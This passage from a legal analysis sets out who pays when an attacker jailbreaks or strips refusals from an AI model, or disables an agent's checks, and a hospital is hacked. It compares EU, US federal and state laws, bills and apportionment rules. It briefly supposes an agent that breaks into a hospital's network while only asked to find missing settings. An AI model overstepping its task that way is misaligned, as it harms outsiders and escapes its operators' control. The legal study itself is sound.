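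A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification, and the cause was within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. The developer of a hosted model clearly has that ability, so it could be liable for not fixing a jailbreak that researchers discovered after launch. The developer of an open-weight model can also supply updates, but its control is weaker because users don't have to install them.

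A manufacturer also has control over changes that it "authorises or consents to". Most open-weight licences let anyone modify the model, so the patient could argue that the developer consented to the removal of the model's refusals. The developer would reply that general permission to adapt a model is not consent to this change. A licence clause against removing safeguards would strengthen that reply, even if it didn't prevent anyone from removing them.

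If the patient lost that argument, she would have to show that the developer released a model that was already defective because its refusals were so easy to remove. Much the same argument worked against the maker of the post-hole digger in *Hoover*.

### The user's crime does not reduce the developer's share

Article 13 contains the rule that helps the patient most. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the other person's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A developer whose defective model helped the attacker would owe the patient all the compensation the directive and national law allow, even if a court thought the attacker bore 90% of the blame. The American gun statute, by contrast, treats a shooter's crime as the only proximate cause in a design claim.

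Under this rule, the developer has no reason to argue about percentages of fault, so the dispute is only about whether the model was defective. If it was not, the developer owes the victim nothing under the directive, even if the attacker has little money. The directive still allows her to sue for negligence under national law.

A developer that has paid the patient could seek recourse under national law against the attacker, who has only $0.5 million. It might recover more from another business. Companies liable under the directive for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can pursue the others. A company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to pursue that firm, which protects the firm without affecting the patient's claim.

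### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is treated as its manufacturer. DataGuidance, a legal research service, notes that software changes count the same as any others. A system's continued learning can also count.

The definition of a substantial modification works badly when someone removes a model's refusals. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial only if it creates or increases a hazard and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. Removing refusals plainly increases the hazard, but any competent risk assessment will have foreseen it. Someone who removes the refusals from a carefully assessed model may therefore never become its manufacturer,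 while a careless developer that overlooked the possibility could argue that the modifier is now the manufacturer. Using the EU's computing threshold for new models would not help, because removing refusals takes far too little computing to reach it.

Supplying a product or putting it into service counts only in the course of a commercial activity. This requirement probably excludes both a hobbyist who posts an altered copy for free and the hospital's attacker. Ordinary tort law still applies to them, but neither can pay $10 million.

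A business that retrains a model and sells the result escapes liability if it proves that the defect lies in a part of the product its changes did not affect. For example, a company that adapted a model to a new language could use this exemption if the flaw was in the original model, but it would need to know whether its own training had weakened the model's refusals.

The employer whose administrator switched off the agent's checks could also be liable under the directive. American products liability law does not fit such a claim because the employer never sold the agent. In the EU, a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and the employer used the agent in its business. The patient could argue that an agent able to attack other people's networks is defective if one administrator can disable every check on it. Under Article 13, the administrator's act would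 not reduce what the employer owed.

### Free models and national differences

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that somebody develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A company can supply a product commercially without charging for it, so giving the software away is not enough to qualify for this exemption. Moonshot AI and Alibaba publish weights partly to win paying customers, so they would struggle to qualify. A university or a hobbyist would have a much better chance.

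The exemption does not protect the next business in the chain. The company that built its agent on a hobbyist's altered copy is the agent's manufacturer and is liable for defective components it chose to include. Its technician asked only for some missing settings, and the agent broke into a hospital's system. The court would presume a defect because a break-in during an ordinary repair is an obvious malfunction. The patient could probably recover damages from the company without proving that it was careless.

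Each member state has until 9 December 2026 to pass the directive into national law. States may not make the rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it. They can decide how much to award for pain, and in some circumstances whether to keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. That defence would rarely help here, because AI refusals are well known to be weak. States may also set up compensation schemes for victims when no liable party can pay, preferably without public money.

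In a country that misses the deadline, the patient could not enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they could. Models already on the market remain under the 1985 rules, so the new rules do not cover most of the open-weight models that people can download today.

### California's law on autonomous AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. A defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Supporters argued that people and companies should not escape liability by blaming the AI itself, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The industry groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet objected that the bill was premature and would increase liability.

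The law's ban on blaming the model would do little in the hospital case, because the developer would blame the attacker instead. According to the website Humanoid Liability, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, argue comparative fault, and show that they took ordinary care. The law therefore does not change how liability is divided between user and developer.

It matters more when an altered model does something nobody asked for. The company whose agent broke into the hospital while looking for settings could not defend itself by saying the agent acted alone, but it could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the break-in. The two arguments are similar, so judges will have to decide how far a defendant can use the second to make the first.

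### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal products liability claim for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it as *S. 2937* on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise, and strictly liable for a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. On the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), lawyers who defend manufacturers call these categories familiar but distrust the changes to them. They also object that the bill's findings blame chatbots for teenagers' deaths before any court has established liability.

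The bill would impose strict liability for products that are dangerous when people use or misuse them "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". That wording is more favourable to the patient than the European recitals, because it does not exclude unreasonable misuse. The bill does not exempt free models. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, whenever the harm happened, so it would cover models already in circulation. It also covers financial injury, but only individuals and attorneys general could sue, so the hospital probably could not.

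#### Modification and misuse

The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system, which includes the hospital's attacker.

Developers anticipate that users will remove refusals, so this change would usually fail this test. The developer then could not use the bill's exemption for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. Even if the exemption applied, it covers only strict liability, so the patient could still claim that the developer designed the system carelessly.

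The same definition would help the modifier, who becomes liable as a developer if he makes a substantial modification. The attacker would be liable anyway, because the bill covers deployers who intentionally misuse a product. A hobbyist who only removed the refusals and posted the altered copy might not be liable. The patient's best argument for holding the hobbyist liable is that the bill counts fine-tuning as part of a product's design and treats anyone who designs a product as a developer.

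A use that the developer intended can be neither a misuse nor a substantial modification. If the developer does not specify an intended use, the court infers one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product. A company that advertised a model without refusals to hackers would have trouble calling a hacker's attack with that model a misuse.

#### Who pays under the bill

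If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording combines two conflicting rules. Joint and several liability lets the injured person collect all the damages from either party, while liability for a portion limits each party to its own share. If a jury assigned the developer 30% of the responsibility, the patient could collect the full $10 million from it under the first rule but only $3 million under the second.

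The bill does cover the reverse problem, in which the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. A deployer can then be liable in the developer's place and may seek repayment from it. This would help the patient if a company had deployed a foreign model, but not if the deployer is an attacker with $0.5 million, and no provision makes the developer pay the attacker's share.

The employer in the switched-off version might avoid liability under the bill. A court would have to dismiss a deployer on request if the developer is in the case and can pay, unless the deployer itself substantially modified or intentionally misused the product. The employer could argue that its administrator did both without its permission. The injured woman could still sue the employer for negligence under state law, which the bill would displace only where the two conflict.

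### The proposals about AI agents

After the Hugging Face breach, Congress turned its attention to AI agents that hack without being told to. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September 2026. At a hearing the next day, Hawley gave an example of the harm he had in mind: "they crash a hospital ER".

Reports conflict on whether the two senators formally introduced their bill. On October 1, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley had announced plans to introduce a bill. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported the same day that the senators had introduced it. Hawley's press release used the word "announce". Without a bill number to confirm that it was introduced, it is safer to call it an announced proposal.

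Accounts of its contents differ too. Roll Call described liability for reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the proposal would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

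The difference between these accounts affects the patient's chances of winning against the developer. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious danger, which a developer that had tested and layered its safeguards would almost never have done. Under a "should have known" test, which is close to ordinary negligence, a jury could find against a developer whose safeguards had merely fallen behind its competitors'.

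The existing hacking law bars civil suits over negligently designed software, so the broader version would be a considerable change. The existing law also defines the losses people can sue over mainly as damaged data and repair costs. The hospital's losses would fit that definition more easily than a patient's physical injury, unless the senators changed it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further on October 7 with a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A week earlier,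 Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had urged senators to adopt strict liability.

This kind of strict liability is easiest to defend when no human intended harm. The hacking law requires intent, and Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something criminal "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In the hospital case, someone is plainly liable. A drafter could reasonably exclude intentional misuse, as the Rhode Island bill Weil helped design does. If the CLAIM Act covered such cases, it would be the American law or bill most generous to the patient, because even a developer with excellent safeguards would have to pay her.

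The Trump administration also talks about liability, but it wants to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that under the best approach to safety, "creators are liable for what they build and generate." *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who replied that existing law has not settled whether developers must secure their models against misuse or whether users share the responsibility.

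### A model bill for the states

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026) is a template for state legislatures. It is separate from the institute's model legislation on catastrophes and could apply to a single injury. According to the institute's summary, the developer counts as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. Because removing refusals is foreseeable, the developer would stay responsible for both the hobbyist's and the attacker's copies.

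Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with shares that depend on what each contributed. The proposal would void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto a business customer. It would also rule out the defence that a model acted on its own, which California has already done.

This is the clearest of the American texts on altered models, but it is weak because it relies almost entirely on foreseeability. Even if a modifier added a dangerous ability that the original never had, the developer would remain the manufacturer if it could have foreseen that somebody might do so. Asking who added most of the danger, as Weil does, would separate those cases better.

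### Proposals to protect developers

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a national AI law. According to the news site The Fulcrum, the White House thought developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability. Applied literally, the recommendation would mean that the patient could recover only the attacker's $0.5 million in every version of the hospital case. Even a developer that had ignored repeated warnings about the attacker's account could avoid liability, unless Congress added an exception like the gun statute's for negligent entrustment.

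This may be consistent with Bessent's later remark. Creators could be responsible for what their systems do unprompted, and users for what they make the systems do. But that division leaves out the creators' part in deciding how hard the safeguards are to remove.

Republicans in Congress had not agreed on it either. In the same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg analysed. The draft would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. If that duty extended to outsiders, the patient could argue that the attack was foreseeable, much as she would under ordinary negligence law.

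Some liability protections are much narrower. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI and protects a defendant when another person uses its system in a prohibited way. But only the state attorney general can enforce the act, so its protection does not stop the patient from suing for negligence. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 federal bill would protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. Developers would first have to publish a description of the model and its key design specifications, according to the financial news site PYMNTS. The attacker was not practising a licensed profession, so the bill would not affect the patient's claim either.

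#### Protection in return for certification

In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI that year, proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Developers that chose to take part would in return gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

Certification could have some advantages over lawsuits. Experts would examine the safeguards before anyone was hurt and could update their standards faster than courts decide cases. Developers would know in advance what they had to do, and the system would reward them for agreeing to be checked.

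Providing that certainty would leave the patient without a claim against the only defendant able to compensate her. The standard would also depend on the certifiers. If developers chose and paid them, certifiers would have a reason to compete by being lenient, and no jury would examine the result afterwards. For an open-weight model, a certificate would mean little unless the certifier had removed the model's refusals and then tested it.

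Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, relies more on ordinary tort law. Among other things, it is meant to "clarify and reinforce the common law", set transparency rules for the most advanced systems, and create a three-year national learning period to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules.

The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compares ordinary tort liability, immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, and no-fault funds. It favours studying combinations of them. A combination would answer the main objection to Ball's trade if developers that gained protection also had to pay into a fund for people like the patient.

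### The hospital case under each text

The table applies each law or bill to an attacker who deliberately got past a model's safeguards. In every row, the attacker would be liable under national or state tort law, whether or not he could pay.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the user or modifier | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Enacted; covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 | A commercial modifier can become the manufacturer; the attacker probably cannot | Owes full compensation if the model was defective, despite the crime; otherwise nothing under the directive |
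| California AB 316 | Enacted; in force | Cannot blame the AI for acting autonomously | Can still blame the attacker |
| Texas act | Enacted; in force | The attorney general can penalise prohibited uses | Protected from state enforcement over others' prohibited uses, but not from her negligence claim |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill, introduced September 2025 | Liable as a developer for intentional misuse | Liable if careless or if the model was defective; unclear whether for the whole loss |
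| Hawley-Murphy proposal | Announced; formal introduction unconfirmed | Liable for reckless deployment | Liable for reckless design, or for lacking reasonable safeguards, depending on the wording |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | No clear change | Liable even if careful, provided the final text covers intended misuse |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Template for states | Replaces the developer as manufacturer only after an unforeseeable alteration | Remains the manufacturer after its refusals are gone; can be jointly and severally liable |
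| White House recommendations | Proposal to Congress | Pays alone, up to $0.5 million | Owes nothing for a third party's misuse |
| Lummis bill | Bill, 2025 | No change | No change, because no licensed professional was involved |
| Ball's certification plan | Proposal, 2025 | Pays alone if the developer holds a certificate | Owes nothing if certified; otherwise liable for carelessness |

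## How are the shares set, and who bears the share nobody can pay?

Most of these laws and bills leave the division of damages to state law, which varies. Some states use joint and several liability, which lets the injured person collect the full amount from any liable party. Others use several liability, which limits each party to its own share, and many mix the two. Under all of these rules, a jury usually assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, even if only to determine what the defendants owe each other afterwards.

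A developer that took reasonable care gets no percentage in a negligence case, and no rule for dividing damages can make it pay.

### How a jury arrives at a percentage

The apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* tells juries to consider each party's conduct, including whether it knew of the danger or intended the harm, and how closely that conduct is connected to the injury. It has no formula for turning these factors into a share.

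A recent verdict against Tesla involved a user who overrode a safeguard and hurt outsiders. In April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while he looked for a dropped phone. He hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. He had engaged Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, but according to Expert Institute, a company that supplies expert witnesses, he then pressed the accelerator, which disabled the system's braking.

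The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs criticised Tesla for letting Autopilot run on unsuitable roads and for doing too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million in compensatory damages, or $42.57 million, and all of the $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused a $60 million settlement offer. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed Tesla's appeal as pending in July.

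If McGee had sued over his own injuries, his 67% share of the fault would have barred him from recovering anything in most states. The people he hit were not at fault, and neither is the patient, so no share of fault counts against their claims.

### Comparing a crime with carelessness

McGee was careless, but the hospital's attacker meant to do damage, and juries can assign a criminal nearly all the fault. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (Indiana Supreme Court, 2013), Joseph Pryor had robbed and murdered James Santelli in a motel room. The motel's owner had hired Pryor as a maintenance man without asking about his criminal record, given him a master keycard, and left the card working after he quit two days later. The motel had had four armed robberies in less than four years. The jury assigned 97% of the fault to Pryor, 2% to the owner and 1% to Santelli, so the owner owed $41,400 of the $2.07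 million in damages.

The trial judge thought the evidence did not support those percentages and ordered a new trial on them, and the state's highest court upheld the order. A provider that keeps serving an account it has flagged for attempted attacks resembles the owner who left the keycard working, and it could benefit from a similarly lopsided verdict.

Some courts would not let a jury make this comparison. They reason that a careless party should not pay less because of the crime it had a duty to guard against. Otherwise, a worse crime would probably shrink the careless party's share. The Indiana court cites decisions from Kansas, Florida and Tennessee that take this view. Florida's version has an odd consequence. McGee's distraction cut the compensatory damages Tesla owed by two thirds, but a foreseeable crime would not have reduced the damages owed by a company whose carelessness led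 to it.

Indiana, Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota do compare careless and intentional wrongdoing, and the Utah Supreme Court's *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015) did the same under a statute that defines fault broadly. The argument for comparing them is that a careless motel owner should not have to pay as if he were a murderer. Comparison does not always favour the careless party. The Indiana court had earlier upheld a verdict that gave a business more of the fault than the attacker, because the crime could not have happened if the business had kept him out.

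#### Owing the wrongdoer's share as well

Under the compromise in Section 14 of the Restatement's apportionment volume, the jury still assigns percentages, but a party liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Under this rule, the motel owner would have owed 99% of the damages instead of 2%. Indiana rejected the section because its legislature had abolished joint liability in such cases and given defendants no right to recover from each other. The owner would have had to pay the murderer's share and could not have recovered it from him.

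In the hospital case, section 14 best fits the employer whose administrator switched off the agent's checks. The Utah court held that an employer must take reasonable care to control an employee who is using the employer's property, even if he is acting outside his job. The duty applies when the employer knows it can control him and should know that it needs to. The administrator used his employer's agent, so in a state that accepted both this duty and section 14, a careless employer would owe the administrator's share as well as its own. In Utah, the employer could have part of the fault assigned to him and pay only its own share.

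A developer would argue that it made a tool and never took on the job of protecting strangers from criminals. The patient would answer that safeguards against hacking exist to prevent this kind of attack. Her argument is stronger against a provider that ignored a warning about the attacker's account than against an open-weight model's publisher, who never knew the attacker existed.

Goldberg and Zipursky object to the Restatement's whole approach because, they say, it turns the question of whether a defendant is responsible, which courts treat as a matter of duty and causation, into a question of percentages. This objection would matter to a developer that lost the argument over duty, since under section 14 a small percentage would no longer protect it.

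### Dividing the $10 million

Suppose that in the jailbreak version a separate hosting company runs the model and manages the user accounts. The jury finds that the developer and the host were both careless, and assigns 70% of the responsibility to the user, 20% to the developer and 10% to the host.

Under several liability, the user owes $7 million, the developer $2 million and the host $1 million. The user has only $0.5 million, so the patient collects $3.5 million and bears the other $6.5 million.

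Under joint and several liability, which the EU directive also applies to companies liable for the same damage, she collects all $10 million. She could take the whole amount from the developer, which would then have to pursue the others. The usual way to settle up is to divide the unpaid $6.5 million between the developer and the host in proportion to their fault, which is two to one:

developer: $2 million + ⅔ × $6.5 million = $6.33 million

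host: $1 million + ⅓ × $6.5 million = $3.17 million

Some states reallocate the unpaid share in this way from the start, so the patient collects the larger amounts directly from each company. Courts that refuse to count a foreseeable crime when they set the shares reach nearly the same result, because they would divide the loss between the two companies alone.

#### California's split

California uses one rule for economic losses and the other for non-economic ones. *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992), a California Supreme Court case about a missing machine guard, shows how this works. Mark DaFonte was 15 and on his second day of work at a ranch when the conveyor belt of a grape harvester pulled in his arm. The jury assigned 40% of the fault to the harvester's manufacturer, 45% to his employer and 15% to him. He could not sue his employer, which owed him only workers' compensation.

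The court had ruled in 1978 that culpable defendants, not the injured person, should bear the risk that somebody cannot pay. In 1986 voters passed Proposition 51, which changed this rule for non-economic damages on the ground that it was unfair to make defendants with money pay for other people's fault. The manufacturer therefore did not have to pay the employer's 45% of DaFonte's $300,000 in non-economic damages, but it remained jointly liable for his economic losses.

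In the hospital case, the developer and the host would together owe all $6 million of the patient's economic losses, split two to one. Of the $4 million for pain, the developer would owe only its $0.8 million share and the host only its $0.4 million share. If the attacker's money went towards her pain, she would collect $7.7 million. If it went towards her economic losses, it would only reduce what the companies paid, and she would collect $7.2 million.

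The attacker himself could not use Proposition 51 to reduce what he owes. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), a jury found a sheriff's deputy 20% responsible for the death of a man he had pinned to the ground. The California Supreme Court held that the deputy owed all $8 million of the non-economic damages, because the statute does not let someone who commits an intentional wrong reduce his liability by citing other people's carelessness. Careless defendants, however, can cite an intentional wrong. According to Midpage's summary of the case, a California appeals court in 1991 let them reduce their liability by blaming an absent attacker. The hospital's attacker would therefore owe $10 million on paper, and the developer could still use his 70% share to reduce its own liability.

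#### If the developer's share changes

The host's share stays at 10% throughout the table, and only the developer's and user's shares vary. The California figures assume that the attacker's $0.5 million goes towards compensation for the patient's pain.

| Developer's share | User's share | Several: patient collects | Several: developer pays | Joint: developer pays in the end | California: patient collects | California: developer pays in the end |
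|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | $3.17 million | $7.1 million | $2.2 million |
| 20% | 70% | $3.5 million | $2.0 million | $6.33 million | $7.7 million | $4.8 million |
| 40% | 50% | $5.5 million | $4.0 million | $7.60 million | $8.5 million | $6.4 million |

Under joint liability, the patient collects $10 million in every row. Raising the developer's share from 5% to 40% multiplies its payment by eight under several liability, but by only 2.4 under joint liability.

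In the original jailbreak version, the developer hosts its own model and is the only party besides the attacker that can pay. Under joint liability, it would owe $9.5 million after the attacker's contribution, whether the jury assigned it 5% or 40% of the fault. Its lawyers would have little reason to dispute its percentage and strong reason to argue that it took reasonable care. Under several liability, they would argue both that it took reasonable care and that its percentage should be lower.

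### A user nobody can find or name

If a plaintiff leaves the user out of the lawsuit, the jury can sometimes still assign the user a share of the fault. McGee had settled and was not a defendant when the jury assigned him 67%. In the Utah case, the parents of an abused child dropped their claim against the abuser, but the court still let his employer ask the jury to assign him fault. California and Indiana also count the fault of people who are not in the lawsuit.

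States differ on whether a jury can assign fault to someone nobody has identified. Where it can, a developer could blame an unknown jailbreaker for most of the harm, and under several liability the patient would lose that share. If the jury assigned the jailbreaker 70% of the fault, she would collect $3 million.

The defendant normally has to prove the absent person's fault, and for a hosted model the best proof is the developer's own logs. They could raise the user's percentage by showing that he lied about his purpose and tried dozens of times before he succeeded, or raise the developer's by showing that its monitoring had flagged him and nobody acted. In explaining the punitive award in the Tesla trial, Marquette University Law School mentions suggestions that the company had deleted data from the crash.

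A provider that expects to be sued may prefer to keep few records. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, and logging is one way to investigate. Courts could counter this by refusing to let a provider shift blame to an unknown user if it failed to keep records that would have identified that user.

With an open-weight model, neither side has logs, so the developer could not easily show how much work the attacker did to remove the refusals.

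### Recourse and contracts

A party that has paid more than its share can usually seek repayment from the others for their shares, a claim called contribution. Indemnity can move the whole loss to another party under a contract or a rule of law. California courts use a version called equitable indemnity, which divides the loss by fault and spreads an insolvent party's share among those that can pay.

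If the patient collected all $10 million from the developer, the developer could recover $3.17 million from the host and try to get $0.5 million from the attacker. If the host had gone bankrupt, the developer would bear $9.5 million even if the attacker paid. The developer and the host could agree in advance to divide losses differently, perhaps by making the host cover everything its own customers caused, but the patient could still sue either of them.

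The terms of service help the developer much less, because they bind only the user, who has $0.5 million, and not the patient. They might still indirectly affect the patient's claim, because a jury may assign more fault to a user who knowingly broke them.

An indemnity clause could also cost her money under several liability. After paying her its $2 million, the developer could demand that sum back from the attacker under the terms of service. It would then compete with her for his $0.5 million, and if it collected that money first, she would receive $3 million instead of $3.5 million. Lawmakers could prevent this by giving the injured person first claim on his assets.

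### Users too poor to deter

Several liability leaves the patient short of money and does little to make users careful. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied people who cannot pay all they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, so he takes too many risks and too little care.

Suppose a consultant with $0.5 million in assets fine-tunes models for businesses. Retesting a model's refusals would take $8,000 worth of his time and reduce the chance of a $10 million injury from 2% to 1%, preventing $100,000 of expected harm. But even if he is strictly liable, he can lose at most his $0.5 million, so the test saves him only $5,000 on average and he skips it.

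In Ramakrishnan's example of a developer facing a $200 billion catastrophe, negligence gives him a stronger reason to test than strict liability does. Under negligence, he expects to lose $10,000 without the test and only $8,000 worth of his time with it. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds, however, that strict liability produces more care than negligence when precautions require money instead of effort.

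He also has little reason to buy insurance, because about 95% of the premium for $10 million of cover would go toward losses he could never pay.

The hospital's attacker is harder to influence because he expects not to be caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish people who cannot pay from people who are never found. If victims catch a rich wrongdoer only one time in ten, a court could in principle restore the deterrent by multiplying his damages by ten. Multiplying the damages has no effect on a man who already owes more than the $0.5 million he has. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can still deter people with no money to lose, though prison is expensive for society.

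#### What this implies for the developer

Shavell's suggested remedies include making people prove that they have enough assets before they take up a dangerous activity, and compulsory insurance, with an insurer paying the victim first. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that asset requirements can shut out people with little money, which for AI would include many students and small businesses.

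He also suggests extending liability to others who have assets and can control the person causing the harm. The provider of a hosted model fits that description better than the publisher of an open-weight model, which controls only the model's design and the decision to release it.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, think that control over a product's design can be enough reason to make the manufacturer cover what the user can't pay. In their basic model, the best form of strict liability makes the user pay as much as he can and the manufacturer pay the rest. The user keeps some reason to be careful, the manufacturer has a reason to make the product safer, and the price reflects the harm the product does. In the hospital case, this rule would make the attacker pay $0.5 million and the developer $9.5 million, even if the developer had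 been careful.

They also show how this rule can backfire. Suppose a product costs $10 to make. 99% of buyers do no harm and value it at $12.99, while the other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If manufacturers pay for the harm, they must charge $13 to break even. The harmless buyers then leave, and the price rises to $310 because only the harmful ones remain. Society would have been better off if manufacturers had not been liable.

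AI could follow that pattern, because a criminal who expects to steal millions will pay more than a student. But the example depends on sellers being unable to tell the two groups apart. The provider of a hosted model can partly tell them apart, so it could refuse the dangerous customers without charging everyone else more. The publisher of a free open-weight model can't tell its users apart or raise its price. To avoid paying, it would mainly have to make the refusals harder to remove, which may not be possible, or stop publishing. The case for making a developer cover the user's unpaid share is therefore much stronger for hosted models.

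Hay and Spier leave open how far along the chain of companies responsibility should extend. The man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck, and they ask whether all three suppliers should have paid for the 168 deaths. Joint liability makes that question urgent for companies that bear little of the blame. If a jury found a model-sharing site 1% responsible for the attack on the hospital, and the developer was abroad and out of reach, the site would owe $9.5 million.

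Texas avoids this result by generally making a defendant pay the others' shares only if its own share is more than 50%. That would limit the site's bill to $100,000, but it would also limit a developer with a 40% share to $4 million, and the patient would bear most of the loss.

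## Why does motor insurance pay victims of drivers who broke the policy, and could AI insurance do the same?

A driver who cripples a stranger may not have enough money to compensate them, so most countries make drivers buy liability insurance. This would help victims much less if insurers could reject claims whenever a driver had broken the terms of the policy, because drunk and unlicensed drivers cause some of the worst accidents. In Britain and the EU, the insurer has to pay the victim first and can pursue its customer for the breach afterwards.

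### What a British insurer cannot refuse

The UK's Road Traffic Act 1988 requires anyone using a motor vehicle on a public road to have insurance against harm to other people. Under Part VI of the Act, the policy must cover death and injury without limit, and property damage of up to £1.2 million per accident.

Section 148 stops insurers from using certain policy restrictions against victims, including those on the driver's age or health, the number of passengers and "the condition of the vehicle". If a policy requires the owner to maintain his brakes and he neglects them, the insurer must still pay the pedestrian he hits, but can then recover the money from him. The insurer also can't refuse to pay because of something he did after the accident, such as reporting it late.

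Under section 151, once a victim wins a judgment against a driver, the insurer must pay it, even if the insurer has the right to cancel the policy or the driver had no licence. The insurer of a stolen car must also pay people the thief injures, except passengers who knew about the theft. It can then claim the money from the thief. If the policyholder let an uninsured friend drive, the insurer can claim from either of them.

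Insurers have a few defences. They owe nothing if they were not notified of the lawsuit within seven days of its start, or if a court had confirmed before the accident that they could cancel the policy because the customer misled them.

Insurers sometimes try to recover payouts from their own customers. In *Markerstudy Insurance Services Ltd v H* (2024), an insurer sued a policyholder for about £101,000 it had paid out, arguing that he had broken the mileage restriction in his policy.

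The European Court of Justice applied the same principle to a drunk driver in a Spanish case, *Criminal proceedings against Rafael Ruiz Bernáldez* (1996). It held that a compulsory policy cannot deny compensation to third parties because the driver was drunk, but that the insurer may keep a right to recover the money from him. In September 2024 the court ruled that an insurer cannot refuse to compensate an accident victim because the customer made a false declaration. According to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union rules that insurance company cannot refuse*, this holds even if the victim made the false declaration, unless there was an abuse of rights.

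### Drivers who mean to do harm

Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate harm like the attack on the hospital, but British motor insurance makes an exception for victims. In *Hardy v. Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), the Court of Appeal held that the compulsory cover includes injuries a driver causes through a deliberate crime. The House of Lords later agreed.

Lord Justice Laws explained the reasoning in a later case, quoted in the High Court's *Bristol Alliance Ltd v Williams* (2011). Nobody should profit from his own wrong, but Parliament also wanted innocent people protected from criminal drivers "so far as money can do it". To satisfy both principles, the courts treat the policy as covering the victim's claim but refuse the driver any benefit from it.

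Insurers can still exclude deliberate acts in their contracts, as in *Bristol Alliance*. In 2008 a man drove into a department store in Bristol, allegedly in a suicide attempt, and caused more than £200,000 of damage. The store's property insurer paid for the damage and then claimed against his motor insurer, whose policy excluded deliberate acts. The Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's decision and, as Mondaq's *EUI Ltd v Bristol Alliance Ltd Partnership* (2012) explains, held that the exclusion was valid and that the motor insurer did not have to pay.

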